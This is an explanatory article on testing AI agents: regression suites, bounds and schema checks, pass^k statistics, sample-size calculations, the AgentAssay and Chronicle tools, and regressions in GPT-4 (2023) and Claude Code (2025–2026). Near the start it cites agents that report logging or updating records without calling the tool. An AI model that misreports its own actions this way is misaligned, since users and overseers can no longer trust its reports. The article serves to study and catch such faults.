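# Regression testing, bounds checking and schema checks in AI agent development: what they are good for and what they do not prove

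## What a fixed test of an AI agent checks

Software developers have long used regression tests, bounds checks and schema checks. A regression test reruns a task that a program could do before a change, to see whether it still can. A bounds check tests whether a number lies within set limits, and a schema check tests whether data has the form that other software expects. Developers now use all three on AI agents, systems in which a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents answer customers, write code and move money. Developers often give an agent a new model or reword its instructions, and any such change can break something that worked.

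### The agent, its tools and its trials

An agent is built around a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and its arguments. The software, not the model, runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model produces a message without a tool call. One request can take hundreds of rounds. Because tools can change files, databases and accounts, the final message is only part, and often the lesser part, of what the agent has done.

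Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and a customer writes that she has sent back a kettle. The agent looks up the order with one tool, reads the returns policy with another, and calls a third with an order number and an amount, which transfers the money. It then tells the customer that her refund is on its way.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026, defines useful terms for testing such a system. A task is one test case with defined inputs and success criteria. Here, the inputs are the customer's message and a shop database in a known condition, and the success criterion is the refund that ought to result. Each run of the agent on a task is a trial, and the trace is the trial's full record, including every tool call and its result. A grader, which may be a piece of code, a second language model or a person, decides whether the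 trial passed. The final state is the condition of the database when the trial ends.

An agent's closing message may not match the final state. For example, the agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, found agents built on leading models that reported logging or updating something without calling the tool for it. A grader that read only the last message would have passed them, but a few lines of code can check whether the trace contains the call.

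In a static evaluation, developers run the agent on a fixed set of inputs with fixed pass criteria, or apply such criteria to recorded output. Static evaluation is easily confused with static analysis, in which nobody runs the agent. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes static analysis as the inspection of prompts, tool schemas, policies and workflows before deployment. Its example, which fits the shop, is a gap that a careful reader can find before the first trial: the prompt tells the agent to issue refunds, but no tool lets it check whether the returned item has arrived.

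Other tests change in response to what the agent does. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a second language model plays the customer and replies to whatever the agent writes, so two trials of the same task can go quite differently. The two kinds of test overlap, since each τ-bench task has a single correct final database and the grading is as fixed as in any static evaluation. Bousetouane's tests are more reactive, with 50 turns of adversarial conversation per run.

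### Three checks on one refund

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that an output must have. For the refund tool, the schema might require an order number and a numeric amount, and the bounds check might cap that amount at, say, 100 dollars. For the regression suite, the shop keeps 50 tickets that the agent solved last month. It restores the database to its earlier state for each ticket and has the new version of the agent solve it again. Ticket 17 is about the kettle, which cost 40 dollars.

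| Check | Criterion | Call that passes | Call that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | The call has an order number and a numeric amount | Order W1042, amount 40 | Order W1042, amount "forty dollars" |
| Bounds check | The amount is at most 100 dollars | Order W1042, amount 40 | Order W1042, amount 400 |
| Regression suite | Last month's 50 solved tickets still end in the right refund | Ticket 17: order W1042, amount 40 | Ticket 17: order W1042, amount 46, because the agent now adds postage that the policy excludes |

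The 46-dollar refund matches the schema and stays under the limit, so only the regression suite catches it. Matching the schema is the weakest of these requirements, and providers can enforce it while the model generates its output.

A bounds check catches only the values that its bounds exclude. The 100-dollar ceiling comes from Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent, which also caps the conversation at ten turns and requires a call that verifies the customer's identity. Barke and Murali suggest a tighter rule that the refund must be more than zero and no more than the order's total. With the ceiling alone, a 90-dollar refund on a 30-dollar order passes, and so does a refund of minus 40 dollars. Three separate 90-dollar refunds to the same customer also pass, unless the test adds up the amounts over the whole trace.

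If a shop checks its refund limit only in the test suite, developers learn whether the agent stayed within it in the test conversations, but the shop has no protection when real customers write in. The same check inside the refund tool blocks every excessive call, whatever led up to it. τ-bench enforces some rules in its tools and leaves others to the agent. Its tools return an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out how many bags an airline passenger must pay for.

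All three checks can pass on a refund that the shop should never have paid, for example when the customer may still have the kettle. Barke and Murali make the general point that a tool call can satisfy its schema without being supported by anything the agent has established. Comparing final states also leaves gaps. Yao and colleagues describe a pass on their own benchmark as possibly necessary but not sufficient, since an agent might issue the correct return, and leave the database in the correct state, without first getting the confirmation that the policy requires.

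Anthropic separates regression tests from capability tests, which are also fixed tests but cover tasks that the agent mostly fails so far. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate, so that the team has something to improve. A regression suite should pass nearly 100% of the time, and a drop signals a problem. Once the agent handles a type of ticket dependably, its capability test can move to the regression suite, where failures are no longer expected. A regression suite therefore consists of tasks the agent has already managed, and an agent with a perfect score can still fail on anything the team has not thought to include.

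These checks are appealing largely because they are cheap. Comparing 40 with 100 takes a computer almost no time, costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, whereas a human reviewer or a second language model may give different answers. Developers can repeat the comparison after each change, before any customer uses the new version. Most of the expense is in running the agent, which a team can avoid by grading recorded traces. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

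A fixed test can also fail good work. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, in part because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after this and other faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it. Anthropic therefore recommends reading traces before trusting a score, and grading what the agent produced rather than the exact sequence of steps it took.

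### When the same test gives different results

An agent's results can vary between runs even when the grader is reproducible. Language models normally generate text partly at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set that randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it and ran each task five times. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it consistently. The remaining sources of variation include rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on a provider's servers.

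Two measures describe such an agent. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, and Yao and colleagues proposed it for work such as customer service, where consistency matters. If the refund agent solves a ticket in 75% of trials, the chance of at least one success in three independent trials is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance of three successes is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but pass^k is more relevant when the agent has to solve the same problem for three customers.

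In practice, developers must estimate an agent's true success rate from a limited number of trials. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials on a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Six successes in eight trials give 20/56 for k = 3, or about 36%. Cubing the observed rate of 75% would give 42%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average because the observed rate is uncertain. The benchmark's score is the mean of these estimates over all tasks.

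A suite's pass^k can't be calculated by raising its average success rate to the power k, because some tasks are much harder than others. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of trials. With the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Its measured pass^20, the share of tasks it solved every time, was 47.5%. Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once (its pass@20) but only 11% every time.

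Tasks that an agent solves only some of the time make poor regression tests because they fail at random. Even a set of very reliable tasks will often include a random failure if the set is large. If each of the shop's 50 tickets has an independent 99% chance of passing, all 50 pass in only about 60% of runs. In the other 40%, at least one ticket fails although nobody has changed anything, and repeated trials are needed to tell these random failures from a regression.

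### What a pass leaves open

An agent is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm in the conditions in which people use it. It is resilient if it can keep working, or fail harmlessly and recover, under faults, attacks and changed conditions. A high pass rate does not prove that an agent is either. A regression suite counts two failed tickets the same even if the agent gave up on one and sent the customer a stranger's address on the other. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations they found on τ-bench.

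A test suite in which the tools always work does not check whether an agent is resilient to tool failures. For example, the refund tool might pay out but time out before it confirms the payment, and an agent that simply tries again would pay twice. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites evidence that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects address security, performance, resilience or similar requirements, and that most of those concern security. Resilience is hard to test partly because current agent frameworks rarely let developers cause faults on purpose.

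Few agent projects test systematically for attacks. Of the 157 projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), 137 contain conventional tests, but only eight contain test files for prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to redirect the agent) or similar attacks. The count covers only code repositories, so it omits tests that a team keeps elsewhere.

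The general objection is that tests can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Its best-known statement is in *Notes on Structured Programming*, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote half a century ago. One of his examples was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years, so any feasible test covers a negligible share of them.

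The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes one exception, which is that trying every input proves a function correct if the set of inputs is finite. A programmer can do this for parts of the refund system. For example, a 100-dollar limit inside the refund tool is a single comparison, so the programmer can try it on every amount in cents up to the price of the most expensive order. Nobody can test the whole agent this way, because customers can word a request in endless ways and the agent may respond differently to the same words tomorrow.

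A test can also miss errors in the output it passes. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in auditors' spreadsheets and graded each spreadsheet on about ten selected points. They warn that a passing spreadsheet may still contain errors outside those points. The best of their eleven models passed 69% of single runs and passed all eight runs on 44% of the tasks.

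Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Developers can do that with the refund tool, but they can barely do it with the language model that controls when the tool runs. How far Dijkstra's point holds for agents in practice is an empirical question, which cases from 2023 to 2026 help answer. Some agents and models passed their tests and then failed in use, while in other cases a simple fixed check caught the fault or would have caught it.

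## Detecting that an agent has changed: GPT-4 in 2023 and two test tools of 2026

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied degrading it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) in effect ran a regression test from outside the company. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they put the same questions to the March and June versions of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5.

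One task was to write code. The researchers took 50 recent problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, told the model to produce only code, and sent each reply unaltered to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's March version passed on 52% of the problems and its June version on 10%. GPT-3.5 fell from 22% to 2%.

Most of this came from added formatting. The June version of GPT-4 put three backquotes and the word "python" before its code and three more backquotes after it. Chat windows use these marks to display code, but the Python interpreter treats them as a syntax error and runs none of the file. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text from the replies, GPT-4 scored 52% in March and 70% in June. The model had become better at solving the problems, even though its replies were nearly useless to any program that ran them directly.

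Someone reading the replies in a browser would hardly have noticed the change. But in a pipeline, the developer writes each program to handle the kind of output the previous one produced at the time. The same study also tested an agent that improved between March and June. It was built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, and searched Wikipedia to answer questions. It needed each model reply in a set format. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but ignored the format, so the agent returned only an error message about output it could not parse. The agent's answers matched the expected ones on 1.2% of questions in March and 37.8% in June, and the researchers think formatting problems explain part of the gap.

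A fixed check is very good at catching this sort of fault. Code that parses each reply as Python would have caught the backquotes on the first trial, and a drop from 26 passes to 5 on 50 problems is far too large to be luck.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study did not show that GPT-4 had become less able, as much of the press and public believed. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which is so long and expensive that companies never repeat it for their largest models. Companies then adjust the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to do regularly and can bring out an ability or suppress it. A model may therefore still have an ability that it no longer shows when given the old prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the study had never checked whether the June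 code was correct once the marks were removed. The 70% score, which appears in a later revision of the study, supports this objection.

In the first version of the study, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. All 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" while the June version almost always answered "composite". The replies that appeared to work through the problem listed the possible divisors but skipped the division. On this reading, GPT-4's usual guess had changed, and its score fell so far because the right answer was always "prime".

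Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that gave the same answer every time would score 50%, which is close to the June score but far below the March one. The choice of composites probably explains the higher March score. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, and the March version could apparently spot the easy ones. The June version had also stopped working step by step, although the prompt asked for it, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

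A regression suite can have the same flaw. If the customer deserves a refund in all 50 of the shop's saved tickets, an agent that refunds everyone scores 100%, and a new version that has learned to refuse bad claims cannot score higher. The suite also needs tickets where the agent should refuse a refund.

A change in behaviour can still be harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned that it may break software built on the model. Whether the model has lost the ability matters to the developer mainly in choosing a repair. Stripping the backquotes or rewording the prompt may be enough if the ability is still there, but otherwise the developer needs another model.

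OpenAI already offered "snapshots", dated versions that it left unchanged, but kept each one for only a few months. Providers now commonly offer pinned versions alongside general names that they can redirect to a newer model. Developers who use a pinned version decide when to update and can run the regression suite first, while those who use a general name may get the update on any day. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one such name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

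An agent can change even when its model version is fixed. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, recommend recording the prompt, model version, sampling settings, tools and permissions together, and holding them fixed during a run. If a result changes, the developer can then at least see which of these changed with it. The provider's servers and the software around the model can also change, which mattered in the Claude Code failures of 2025 and 2026.

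### Why one rerun settles little

An unchanged model can also give different answers to the same question, so Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on their 1,506 opinion-survey questions. The two runs differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, answers differed on 27% of questions, several times more than chance would explain.

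Agents vary more visibly because an early difference affects every later step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They used three models in two kinds of agent software and repeated every run ten times. An unchanged agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one pair of trials, the model's first 93 tokens (words or fragments of words) were identical. The agent then planned to "search" for a piece of code in one trial and to "check" the source in the other. It looked in different places and fixed the bug in only one of the trials.

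In both of those trials, the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, was set to zero. This did not make the scores steadier, and it cut the share of problems that DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4%. A team that lowers the temperature only for its tests is therefore testing a different agent from the one its customers use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing so for this reason.

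How many trials does it take, then? Suppose the shop's agent handles 90% of tickets correctly and the team wants to know if a new version has slipped to 87%. By convention the team might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of noticing a fall of this size if it has happened (80% power). The number of trials needed for each version is

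n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket adds the variances of a single trial under the two versions. The divisor is the square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many trials.

| Old pass rate | New pass rate | Trials needed per version |
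|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | about 1,770 |
| 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 90% | 70% | about 60 |
| 90% | 68% | about 50 |

A team that runs 50 trials per version can therefore reliably detect only a fall to about 68% or lower. If the true rate has fallen to 87%, the comparison will flag the change about 7% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. Small test sets are still worth running because very large faults like the backquotes are common, but a roughly unchanged score is weak evidence against a modest regression.

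The formula assumes independent trials, and a team with 50 tickets can't get 1,770 independent trials by running each one 35 times. *evalci* (2026), a programming library that does this kind of calculation, has a separate method for repeated answers to one question, because treating them as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. Miller found a similar problem on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct margin of error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Running each ticket 35 times can show that the new version is worse at those 50 tickets, but it is much weaker evidence about how the new version handles refunds in general.

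### Getting an answer from fewer trials

Developers of ordinary software save time by rerunning only the tests that exercise the code they changed. This mostly fails for agents because, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out, developers can't tell directly from a change to an agent which test questions it affects. Rewording one sentence in the prompt could alter how the agent handles any ticket. Developers therefore have to save time by making better use of the trials they run.

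One way is to compare the versions ticket by ticket. An average hides changes that cancel out. On a medical exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers had changed. Suppose the old version of the shop's agent passes 450 of 500 tickets and the new one passes 435, which is again 90% against 87%. From the totals alone, the difference could easily be chance. But suppose 20 tickets went from pass to fail and five from fail to pass. The 475 tickets with unchanged results don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, the other 25 should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to five would occur only about four times in 1,000, so this result is good evidence of a regression.

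This calculation is McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies to tasks that an agent solves on every attempt under one setting but not under another. It helps only if the two versions tend to pass and fail the same tickets. If 60 tickets had become worse and 45 better, the totals would be identical, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. Random failures make tickets change in both directions like this, so it helps to run each ticket several times and compare the averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a model that solves half of them. Two models must differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from their totals alone. Comparing them problem by problem lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem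 lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Another way is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in a 1947 book, the tester picks two hypotheses, say that the agent passes 90% of the time or that it passes only 80%. After each run, the tester updates the ratio of how likely the results so far are under the second hypothesis to how likely they are under the first. The ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. The tester stops and accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio falls to about 0.105, or the second if it reaches 18. These limits hold the risk of a false alarm to about 5% and of a missed regression to about 10%.

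Twenty passes or five failures in a row are enough to end the test, but mixed results take longer. On average the test needs about 54 trials whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same error risks. The tester must set the limits beforehand. A team that runs an ordinary test, checks the result after every trial and stops when it likes the answer will get far more errors than it expects.

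### AgentAssay: three verdicts and a fingerprint

AgentAssay, released in March 2026, is a testing tool built on these ideas. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) starts from the cost of testing. A suite of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each requires 5,000 agent runs. At $5 to $15 per complex run, one regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

The tool gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. To test an agent against a minimum pass rate, it runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of such experiments. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's example the minimum is 85%. An agent that passes 45 of 50 trials has an interval from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive although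 the observed rate is 90%. At the same rate, 100 trials are still too few, and 200 are just enough for a pass. When a team uses the tool to control releases, a person decides what to do about an inconclusive result. The inconclusive verdict is an improvement on test reports that show only pass or fail, however weak the evidence.

To compare two versions, the tool applies a standard significance test to their pass rates. It also requires the observed fall to be at least some minimum size, so that a test with very many trials doesn't block a release over a trivial difference. If the team sets the minimum at 10 points and the true fall is exactly 10 points, the observed fall will be below 10 about half the time, however many trials the team runs. The tool can therefore flag the regression only about half the time, although the rate should be much higher according to one of the paper's theorems.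 To catch 10-point falls reliably, a team needs a minimum well below 10.

False alarms also accumulate when there are many scenarios. Fifty separate tests at 5% significance would produce two or three false alarms on average even if nothing were wrong. AgentAssay uses a standard correction that raises the standard of evidence for each scenario as the number of scenarios grows. This reduces false alarms but makes small regressions in single scenarios even harder to find.

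Bhardwaj reduces the number of trials needed in several ways, starting with Wald's sequential test. With the settings above, he reports that the fixed-size test needs 109 trials, while the sequential test needs about 52 for a sound agent and 34 for a regressed one. The 34 looks like a mistake, because the paper's formula gives about 54. The tool can also estimate how variable the agent is from about ten preliminary runs, try changes on a cheaper model that behaves similarly, and reuse results from earlier tests.

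The test tool's most original part is the "behavioural fingerprint", which reduces each trace to 14 numbers describing such things as how often the agent used each of its tools, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it met errors and what the run cost. The test tool then checks whether the average fingerprint has changed, using Hotelling's T² test, which compares several averages at once. A pass-or-fail grade gives very little information about a trial, but a fingerprint can reveal that the refund agent has stopped reading the returns policy even while its refunds are still right. The fingerprint doesn't show whether a change is bad, because it also changes when the agent does something that may be harmless, such as starting to check every order twice.

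The experiments covered five models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code), with 7,605 trials at a total cost of 227 dollars. In the main comparison, sequential testing needed 22 trials where the fixed test used 100. Fingerprints detected changes in behaviour with a power of 86%, while testing by pass rate alone had a power of zero.

These results are much less impressive than they look. Every agent passed every trial in the comparison, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect, and the zero is not a failure of pass/fail testing. This also explains why the sequential test took 22 trials in every repetition, since an unbroken run of passes always ends such a test at the same point. For an agent that passes 90% of the time, the saving would be closer to half. The comparison included no deliberately planted fault, so it is hard to tell whether the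 detections behind the 86% figure, which appears as 79% elsewhere in the paper, were correct or false alarms. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with planted regressions are in preparation.

The paper also reports a saving of 100% for the full system, which works entirely from stored traces. Those traces come from the old version, and as Bhardwaj notes, a new version has no traces until somebody runs it. In a regression test, stored traces can therefore save at most the cost of the old version's half of the trials.

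### Chronicle: replaying an incident

Sometimes a developer has changed only the code around the model and wants to know whether a particular accident can happen again. *Chronicle*, a tool from September 2026, records the original run and replays it to find out (Chawla and Koul, 2026). Rerunning the agent would be a poor test, because the model may not make the same mistake and the databases it consulted have changed.

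Developers mark the model calls, tool calls, and decisions about the next step, because a rerun could differ at these points. Each time the agent passes a marked point, Chronicle stores the input and output, with details such as the model version. In a full replay, every marked point returns its stored output, so the run repeats exactly without a model call. In cut-point replay, the developer picks some points to run live with new code, and the rest return their stored outputs.

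One of Chronicle's six test incidents is a refund whose amount came from the order number. In the shop, that would mean paying 1,042 dollars on order W1042. The fix is a cap on refunds inside the refund tool. To test it, Chronicle runs the new refund tool on the model's recorded request, and the test passes if the tool rejects it. The other incidents include an email to far too many people, a deleted production file, and an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about 190,000 dollars, when the user meant to sell about 1,000 dollars' worth.

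A test that replaces every tool with a stand-in returning its recorded result cannot check a repair to a tool, because the repaired tool never runs. The stand-in returns the record of the bad refund going through, whatever the new code would have done. On all six incidents, this method failed both the faulty code and the repaired code. Cut-point replay failed the faulty code but passed the repaired code and harmless edits.

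Because Chawla and Koul had written the incidents, repairs and tests together, they also tried 192 small, automatically generated changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Cut-point tests caught 51 of the altered versions and the stand-in method caught none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 110 behaved the same as the repaired tools on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. None of the 141 would have let the recorded accident happen again.

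Those 110 show the method's main limit, which is that each recording tests only one input. A cap mistakenly set at 1,000 dollars still blocks the 1,042-dollar refund, so the test passes, even though the same cap lets through a 900-dollar refund on a kettle. Here a plain bounds test with values on either side of the intended limit works better than replaying a real accident, and it takes no more effort.

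All six incidents used simulated model responses written in advance, even for the model steps that ran "live" in the tests. This partly guaranteed the perfect repeatability over 20 replays, and the experiment did not test how a real model would react after the tool refused. The agents had three steps each, with no loops or retries. Chronicle raises an error if the new code reaches a replayed point more or fewer times than in the recording, but it misses some changes of order and doesn't yet handle parallel tool calls. A live step that deletes files or pays money needs to run on a harmless copy of the system.

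Replay also can't test a new model or prompt, because the recording contains the old model's replies to the old prompt. A pipeline tested only against GPT-4's recorded answers from March 2023 would have kept passing after June, even though the live pipeline failed on the backquotes in GPT-4's new answers. Developers have to pay for live trials to test that kind of change. Replay is better than live trials for testing a change to the refund tool, because it takes milliseconds, costs nothing in model calls and presents the dangerous request every time.

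### How much a run without failures proves

Suppose the new version passes all n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest p for which this chance is at least 5%, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 clean trials, the agent may still fail up to 1% of the time. A shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month could get 100 of them wrong. One clean run through 50 tickets is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and the 22 straight passes that ended AgentAssay's sequential tests are consistent with a rate of up to about 13%. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a team would need 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

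The 3/n bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Miller's analysis relies on the same assumption, treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. A regression suite consists of tickets that the agent has already solved, so it is nothing like a random sample of next month's tickets. Running 50 tickets six times each gives 300 trials, but they cover only 50 situations.

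A team can get closer to the assumption by regularly drawing fresh tickets at random from recent traffic and having people check the outcomes. The bound then roughly holds for ordinary customers in ordinary weeks, but it gives no protection against somebody who studies the agent and chooses a message that makes it pay.

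## Regressions that tests missed in Claude Code, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic publishes advice on testing agents and has far more traffic and staff than the refund shop, but it has twice had to explain regressions that customers noticed before its tests detected them. Both episodes affected Claude Code, its programming agent, which edits a user's files and runs commands. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, covers faults in the servers that run Anthropic's models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers three changes to the software around the model. The models themselves did not cause either episode, so pinning a model version would not have protected anyone from the server faults.

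### Three server faults in 2025

The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software mistakenly started sending some ordinary requests to servers being prepared for conversations of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many.

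On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Models running on them occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted three days for the larger Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models and about a week for Sonnet 4.

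The third fault was in the step that picks each token. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random from the most likely tokens, typically those that together account for 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Sorting tokens across many chips is slow, so Anthropic used an approximate method that finds the most likely ones quickly and should make mistakes only among the very unlikely ones. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong tokens, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests a server processes together).

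An older workaround had been hiding this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the errors in the approximate method. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 because of user reports. Anthropic never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway.

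### How a suite misses a fault in 0.8% of requests

If a suite sends 500 single requests through the same routing as customers' requests, on average 500 × 0.008 = 4 of them reach the wrong servers, and there is about a 2% chance that none do. Four is still too few to notice, because a misconfigured server gets only some answers wrong. If a quarter of the misrouted requests fail when they would otherwise have passed, the suite has one extra failure. A model that passes 90% of these tests already fails about 50, and that number typically varies by six or seven from run to run.

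Tests could easily have missed the fault even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted. That would affect 80 of the 500 requests. If a quarter of those failed as a result, there would be 20 extra failures, and the pass rate would fall from 90% to 86%. Comparing the totals from 500 trials before and 500 after would detect a fall of that size only about half the time. A suite that runs on unaffected servers cannot detect the fault, however many requests it sends.

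Sticky routing makes the fault harder to catch when testing an agent. If each conversation stays on one server, the fault affects 0.8% of conversations from start to finish and leaves the rest untouched. A suite of 50 long tasks may send thousands of requests, but it covers only 50 conversations, so it has a two-thirds chance of missing the fault.

Anthropic says its evaluations did not show the decline that users reported partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a programming agent that writes a syntax error will usually see the error message when it runs the code and then fix it. The test then passes, even though the repair used more of the user's time and tokens. A bounds check on steps or cost may catch this kind of fault more reliably than a pass/fail grade.

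Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a load-balancing change that looked routine.

The stray characters were much easier to test for. A few lines of code can detect Thai script in the answer to an English question, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test is more likely to catch a rare error in live traffic than in a small test suite. If one reply in 10,000 contained stray characters, a suite of 500 replies would have about a 5% chance of including one, whereas a scan of a million live replies would find about 100. The scan would need to allow for customers who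 had asked for a Thai translation.

A test of the single faulty operation would have been more sensitive to the compiler bug than any score for the whole model. It could run the approximate and exact methods on the same probabilities at many batch sizes and check that both pick the same token as most likely. Anthropic's engineers eventually reproduced the bug in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. The company then switched to the exact method, whose performance penalty had become much smaller.

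### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The reasoning effort setting controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Code's default effort was "high", but the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4 and explained the change in a notice inside the product.

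Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users. One user replied that he had not known about the change until the quality of his results collapsed, and that he lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

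The tests detected the loss in this case, and Anthropic judged it worth accepting. A slight average loss can hide a large one on hard problems, where people most want a strong model, but Anthropic gives no breakdown by difficulty. Anthropic had also made the setting easier to find, and most users still kept medium, but this is poor evidence that they liked it because many people never change a default.

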